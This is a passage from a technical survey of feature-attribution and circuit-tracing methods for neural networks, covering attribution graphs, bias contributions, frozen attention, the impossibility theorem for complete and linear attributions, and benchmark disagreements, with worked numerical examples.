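| RelP | 0.01 and 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching with true gradients | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.01 and 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.74 and 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

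Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on this benchmark, but on average it does no better than attribution patching, which multiplies differences in activation by ordinary derivatives. For components this large, freezing and halving seem to make little difference.

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. On that question, 257 neurons were each credited with at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states.

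One "say a capital" neuron had a consistent effect across 50 such questions, and rescaling its activation changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is good evidence that the method finds neurons with real effects. The division into six groups is less well supported because it rests on 23 neurons selected by hand, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

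### Attribution graphs and their error terms

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) therefore replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder before decomposing anything. The transcoder is a network trained to imitate the MLPs' outputs, with up to 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated outputs at that layer and later ones. Replacing the MLPs also removes their gated products, so no halving rule is needed.

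The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the error for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's production model, was 21.7%. When the 18-layer model ran on transcoder features alone, it predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

To get exact sums for one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors at their original values. At every layer and position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction. For example, if the MLP writes 4.0 in some direction and the transcoder's features reproduce 3.4, the error term is 0.6. With these terms added, all activations and logits match the original model's exactly.

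The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the derivative of the second feature's pre-activation, and the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. In Ameisen and colleagues' formula, this pre-activation is a weighted sum without a bias, so no constant is left over. A transcoder with biases in that sum would need one more term per feature.

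Error nodes play the same role as bias contributions in the full-gradient decomposition. They feed into other nodes, but nothing feeds into them, so tracing stops there. Any constant in an MLP's output that the features don't reproduce also ends up in an error node. Unlike a bias contribution, which comes from a known parameter, an error node represents computation that nobody has identified. On one obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the features behind the model's refusal came from.

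Exactly matching the original model therefore doesn't measure success. A transcoder with no features would also match it, with a graph made of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues instead estimate how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors. In one sample graph this share was 61%, compared with 37% when each feature could write to only one layer. To compute influence, they take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. The resulting scores no longer form an exact signed sum, much like the FullGrad map.

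A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so they also prune it. In one example, a graph with 55 nodes scored 0.70 for how much of the important input it explained, and one with 236 nodes scored 0.87. They call this a completeness score, although the unpruned graph is complete in the additive sense whatever its score.

Experiments on the original models partly support the graphs. When Ameisen and colleagues disabled features one at a time, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graphs. They also applied the same perturbations to the original model and to its corrected, frozen replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The effects differed more in size than in direction, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that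 this is because the replacement's normalization is frozen. In the original model, the divisor grows with the vector, while the frozen divisor stays the same.

### What frozen attention hides

Golden's matrices, RelP and attribution graphs all freeze the attention weights, so they account for the information that moved between two positions but not for why it moved.

In a simple example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, and the model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting part of the mechanism, which is that attention went to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

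The omission is more serious for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph connects the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but leaves out how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that frozen attention makes the graphs essentially useless in such cases. Further experiments pointed to features that mark the correct option, but they regard their account of how these features guide attention as partly conjecture.

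A token that affects the output only by changing where the model attends may get almost no attribution. The prompt gave the 18-layer model the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the N of its acronym, and the model completed it with "DAG". The word "National" had very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly through the attention weights. Their interventions on features couldn't have confirmed this, because those also kept the attention weights fixed.

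One could also decompose the attention scores. Each score is the dot product of a query at the current position and a key at another position, so it is natural to assign its credit to pairs of features. This is difficult because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the suppression leads the model to answer, the suppressed features are at zero and don't appear in the graph, even though their inactivity is part of why the model answers. A ReLU that is off only because of its bias creates the same problem for full-gradients.

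### Later tools and alternatives

In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs of open-weight models. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes the direct effects of features, error nodes and input tokens, and lets users set features to new values to test a graph against the model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, later published replications and extensions. In 2026, Arora and colleagues followed their neuron study with ADAG, which automatically traces a circuit and describes its parts.

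*DePass* (2025) works forwards instead of backwards. It splits the hidden states into components and carries each one through a reformulated forward pass, which gives each component's contribution at every later layer. Park and colleagues take a similar approach with their separate runs for camera and radar.

Other recent work uses true derivatives, which include the shifts in attention and normalization that freezing removes. They describe how a small change would affect the output, but they don't add up to the output. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, averages a transformer's true Jacobian over many tokens and uses the average to translate hidden states into words. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the singular values and directions of an average can differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians. For example, a derivative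 of 1 on one token and −1 on another averages to 0, although the output responds equally strongly on both.

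## Tests of whether complete attributions are more useful

An exact decomposition isn't necessarily a useful explanation. The original FullGrad tests couldn't separate the effect of the bias contributions from that of the post-processing. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) applied the same post-processing to bias contributions and their alternatives, and also compared networks with and without biases.

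### A complete decomposition at every layer

The full-gradient decomposition starts at the input, but Grabska-Barwińska shows that a decomposition of the same kind can start at any layer. Multiply the output of each unit in layer l by the derivative of the score with respect to it, and call the result the unit's activity contribution. Then

f(x) = Σ activity contributions in layer l + Σ bias contributions in all later layers

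The biases up to layer l need no separate terms because they have already affected the activities. In the example network at (2, 1), starting at the hidden layer gives 4 − 2 + 2 = 4.

A network's output can be decomposed exactly in several ways, so choosing between the decompositions requires a test other than exactness. Grabska-Barwińska decomposes the score of 23.7 that VGG-16 gives the class "gazelle" for a photograph of a gazelle. One exact decomposition adds the activity contributions of layer 6 to the bias contributions of layers 7 to 16. Most of the maps she drew from such contributions were concentrated on the gazelle, but the bias contributions of the last convolutional layer were strongest around the edges of the image.

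### Removing biases from trained classifiers

Grabska-Barwińska first measured how much image classifiers depend on their biases by setting the biases to zero in more than 20 published ImageNet networks, without retraining them. Accuracy collapsed in the networks that use batch normalization but barely changed in the six that don't: AlexNet, CaffeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and two versions of InceptionV1. Only one of the six lost more than 1% (CaffeNet according to the main text, but the Caffe version of InceptionV1 according to the supplement).

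In these six networks, removing the biases multiplied all the class scores by roughly the same factor below 1. This preserves the ranking of the classes but makes the network less confident. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes found that classifying with w·x alone greatly lowered accuracy. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues kept the activation pattern that the biases had helped to produce, whereas setting the biases to zero lets units switch on or off. They also used different networks and datasets.

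She then gradually reduced the biases of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 to zero while training each network to reproduce its original outputs. For ResNet-50, she also reduced the stored means in batch normalization to zero. VGG-16 recovered all its accuracy and ResNet-50 more than 99% of it. The earlier collapse therefore shows that the trained networks relied on their normalization offsets, but not that the task requires them.

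In the bias-free ResNet-50, each layer's activity contributions add up to the same total, 20.2 for the gazelle image. In the original network, where the score was 18.3, the totals varied widely between layers and were negative in many. Large areas of the maps also changed sign.

Grabska-Barwińska suspects that biases allow these sign changes. For example, 10 − ReLU(10 − x) equals x whenever x is below 10. At x = 3, the unit outputs 7 and contributes −7, while the bias after it contributes 10. The unit's contribution is negative even though the network outputs x unchanged. Without biases, a single ReLU can copy a positive x only through a positive weight, so its contribution is positive.

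### Comparing a map with maps of other images

Instead of measuring how far the class score changes, Grabska-Barwińska removes pixels, starting with those that the map ranks lowest, until the network predicts a different class. The score is the share of the image's signal that she could remove:

e = 1 − (length of the altered image) / (length of the original image)

Here length means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Someone using a good map should be able to remove a large share without changing the prediction.

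Smooth maps such as FullGrad's have an advantage in removal tests. To correct for this, she repeats the test with maps that the same method produced for other images, and subtracts the resulting score from the original one. For example, if she can remove 40% of the signal with the image's own map and 25% with another image's map, the corrected score is 15 percentage points.

The correction made a large difference. Removing the highest-ranked pixels first from images classified by VGG-16 changed the prediction after about 4% of the signal was lost, whichever method had produced the map. The two orders of removal gave conflicting comparisons of the methods before the correction but largely agreed after it.

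### Activity contributions did better than bias contributions

In every layer of VGG-16, maps of activity contributions scored higher than maps of bias contributions, with both taken as absolute values and enlarged to the size of the image. Summing the activity maps of the top three layers beat the study's version of FullGrad, and summing those of all the hidden layers did better still. Adding the map of gradient times input made the result worse.

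Her version of FullGrad adds up the bias contributions of all channels in a layer before taking absolute values, while the published method, by Srinivas and Fleuret, processes each channel separately. The comparison is therefore good evidence about bias contributions under her post-processing, but weaker evidence about the published method.

For ResNet-50, averaging the top two layers worked best. Ranking pixels by one of these layers made it possible to remove about 10% more of the image's signal than ranking them by maps of other images. Ranking by the plain gradient allowed only about 2% more.

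None of the winning maps is complete, because they use absolute values and because adding activity contributions from two layers counts the same part of the score twice. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that completeness isn't essential for interpretability, and that FullGrad succeeds because it combines layers, not because it decomposes the output exactly.

### Where completeness helped

Her comparison of networks with and without biases had more mixed results. VGG-16 provides little evidence either way, because removing its biases hardly changed the activity maps. The maps from before and after had a correlation above 0.95 in every layer. In the first convolutional layer of ResNet-50 the correlation was only about 0.3, so any effect of completeness had to appear there.

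When she kept the signs, the maps from the bias-free ResNet-50 were more accurate than those from the original. The improvement was statistically clear in the hidden layers below the top two and tended to grow with depth. It disappeared in the top two layers, which gave the best maps in both networks. When she used absolute values, removing the biases had little effect overall.

Tests of attribution maps without signs provide little evidence about exact decompositions. Signed maps are closer to the decomposition, and among them the complete version did better. But even the signed maps are enlarged heatmaps, and the removal test uses only the order of the pixels. Retraining also changed the weights, so completeness may not be the only cause of the improvement. The data support the narrower conclusion that completeness didn't improve the best maps.

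### The theorem on complete and linear attributions

Another way to test an attribution is to use it to predict how the output changes when the input changes. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise their score. Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether one can predict this from an attribution computed for the applicant's own data.

One theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution at an input x and must decide which of two ways the model's output behaves as one feature moves by up to a radius δ. For example, the output might rise in one case and fall in the other. The user's decision rule has a success rate for each behaviour, measured on the worst-case model with that behaviour. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, a total of 1. The theorem states that no rule for reading a complete and linear attribution can achieve a total above 1.

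The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The baseline, or part of it if there are several, lies outside the interval of radius δ. A black image or a typical set of training examples usually satisfies this.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to continue either behaviour outside the interval with linear pieces. The class of ReLU networks is rich enough for any piecewise-linear behaviour.

The proof uses models that are sums of functions of one input each. Linearity makes the attribution to an input depend only on that input's function. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline, regardless of the function's slope near the input.

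Four small functions illustrate this for x = 3 and a baseline of 0, with the behaviour between 2 and 4 in question.

| Function | Slope between 2 and 4 | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x/2 + 1.5·ReLU(x − 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x/2 − 1.5·ReLU(x − 2) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2x − ReLU(x − 2) − 5 | 1 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 2) − 5 | −1 | −5 | 0 | 5 |

The first two functions have opposite slopes but the same attribution, and so do the last two. The first and third are identical between 2 and 4, yet their attributions differ. A user therefore can't tell from an attribution of 5 whether raising x would raise the output, and an attribution of 0 doesn't mean that x has no effect.

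The gradient is 1 or −1, so it distinguishes the slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always show whether the output is sensitive to a feature within a small enough radius, though over larger distances it can fail too. Integrated gradients already made this kind of error on the example network at (1, 0.5), where the attribution to x1 and the local slope had opposite signs.

### Which attributions it covers

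The theorem applies to integrated gradients and to Shapley values with a baseline, including their averages over several baselines. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule depends on how a network computes its function, so it doesn't fit the theorem's definition of an attribution. But it agrees with integrated gradients for networks with one hidden layer, and the four functions above are enough to make it fail.

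Methods whose attributions add up to f(x) instead of a difference fall outside the formal definition. These methods include layer-wise relevance propagation with equal splitting and bias back-propagation. They do no better on the four functions. Each function has only one input, so to be complete they must attribute all of f(3) to it, and f(3) is 0 for all four functions.

The full-gradient decomposition avoids the problem by listing biases separately. For the first and third functions, it assigns 3 to the input and a total of −3 to the biases. For the other two, it assigns −3 to the input and a total of 3 to the biases. The input's entry therefore has the same sign as the slope. OpenBox returns the slope itself.

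The result doesn't apply to bias-free networks because they violate its second assumption. A nonnegatively homogeneous function of one input can't change its slope at x = 2, so it can't represent any of the four functions. Gradient times input is complete on such a network, and dividing each attribution by its input value, if nonzero, gives the exact gradient. The problem with using complete attributions for local questions therefore comes from completeness relative to a distant baseline, or from assigning a constant to inputs that didn't produce it, rather than from completeness itself.

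### Performance on typical models and real data

A worst-case theorem could matter little if the models that cause problems are rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues study the functions a·x^n − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with baselines that average zero and are spread widely enough, any complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. For example, with n = 2 and baselines of −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time.

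They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and, as a separate task, whether the output was especially sensitive to that feature. They then checked these predictions against the actual outputs as they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range.

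Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, every method performed close to random guessing. For integrated gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than an all-zero baseline.

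Some of this failure may come from the first task's use of a positive attribution as a reason to raise the feature. For the linear function f(x) = x with baseline 0, the attribution at x = −1 is −1, even though raising x raises the output. Centring the tabular features made their mean zero, so many features lay below the zero baseline and their attributions had this reversed sign. No feature can lie below a baseline set at its minimum, which may help explain the better results with that baseline. The theorem is unaffected because it covers every possible way of interpreting the attribution.

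The approximation may also have contributed to these scores. Bilodeau and colleagues used 20 samples for integrated gradients, far fewer than Sotoudeh and Thakur's CIFAR-10 networks needed on average for accurate attributions. Exact values would also satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the scores don't measure how well exact values would do in practice.

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the network directly at many inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 evaluations at random points detect such an effect over 90% of the time and never report one that isn't there. This takes a lot of computation, but it directly tests the effect the user wants to know about.

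### Replies to the theorem

Later papers have mostly interpreted or extended the theorem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents it as a result about complex functions, and proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features. It criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, which is only partly fair. They don't offer a better attribution, but they do propose direct evaluation and prove when it works.

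Günther and colleagues treat the theorem as support for their conjecture that only simple functions have useful local explanations at every point. They also show that the impossibility could weaken if the user knows more about the model. For example, Shapley-based explanations become informative if the user knows the model is a shallow decision tree. A developer could therefore make an explanation more useful by disclosing how simple or robust the model is.

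Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, and the theorem shows that having both prevents it from reliably answering questions about local behaviour. It can still be used to divide a difference in output among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem too loosely when they say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

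### Building attributions from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) drop the completeness requirement in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. They keep only linearity from the usual axioms and add a continuity condition under which nearly identical functions receive nearly identical attributions.

This approach starts with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. The user chooses how much each input should receive for every such function. Sums of these functions over many small boxes approximate any continuous function, so linearity and continuity determine the attribution for the whole network. This attribution is a weighted average, or more generally a weighted integral, of the network's outputs over the input space.

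For a ReLU network the integral becomes a sum over linear regions. Each region contributes the value of its local affine map at the region's centre of mass, multiplied by the weight that the user's choice gives to the region:

attribution to input j = Σ weight of region · (w·centre + c)

The weights and centres can differ for each input j. One natural choice is to fix input j at its actual value and average evenly over the other inputs. For the example network at (0.5, 0.25), with both inputs ranging from 0 to 1, this gives the following.

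| Attribution to | Part of the range | Weight | Local map at the centre | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 from 0 to 0.5 (A off, B on) | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| x1 | x2 from 0.5 to 1 (both on) | 1/2 | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| x2 | x1 from 0 to 0.75 (A off, B on) | 3/4 | 0.875 | 0.656 |
| x2 | x1 from 0.75 to 1 (both on) | 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.156 |

The attributions, 1.25 and about 0.81, add up to about 2.06, but the output is 0.75. They are average outputs rather than shares of one output. Raising the output bias by 10 would raise both attributions by 10, and an input that the network ignores would receive the network's average output as its attribution. This choice corresponds to a partial dependence plot, a standard way to show how a model's average output varies with one feature.

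Completeness is still possible in this framework, because weights can be negative. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline adds and subtracts outputs at points that combine actual and baseline values, so it is a weighted sum of this kind. Integrated gradients doesn't satisfy the continuity condition. The function 0.01·sin(1000(x1 − x2)) never exceeds 0.01 in size, but at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x1 and x2 attributions of 10 and −10, which add up to zero as completeness requires.

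Taimeskhanov and Garreau give two arguments against requiring completeness. The first is that completeness with respect to the output conflicts with giving irrelevant inputs no credit. If a function always outputs 2, its inputs have no effect and should receive zero, but complete attributions must add up to 2. Reporting the constant separately, as the full-gradient decomposition does, or measuring the output relative to a baseline resolves the conflict.

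Their second argument is that completeness, linearity and zero credit for irrelevant inputs leave little choice of attribution. They prove that for smooth functions, under a continuity condition, any such attribution equals the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder bounded by the function's curvature. They suggest extending this to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks. But the curvature at a kink grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, so the bound becomes useless. In the example network at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), gradient times input gives (2, 3), while the Shapley value gives (1, 2).

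The framework makes the choices behind an attribution explicit, but it doesn't show that the resulting numbers are useful. Taimeskhanov and Garreau work out which weights best recover the important features of linear models, where the correct answer is known, but we rarely know the correct answer for real networks.

### What a benchmark counts as correct

Independent comparisons of attribution methods often have conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful to the model.

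One reason is that benchmarks can use different definitions of a correct attribution. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews findings that gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Shapley values all assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity the model predicts but help the model cancel noise in another input.

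A benchmark that scores attributions by whether each input is associated with a target signal can penalise an exact decomposition for describing the model correctly. Suppose x1 is the signal plus noise and x2 is the noise alone, independent of the signal. The model x1 − x2 then recovers the signal exactly. At (5, 2) it outputs 3, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives attributions of (5, −2). The benchmark would count the −2 as an error. But the model does subtract x2, and replacing the −2 with zero would make the attributions add up to 5 instead of 3.
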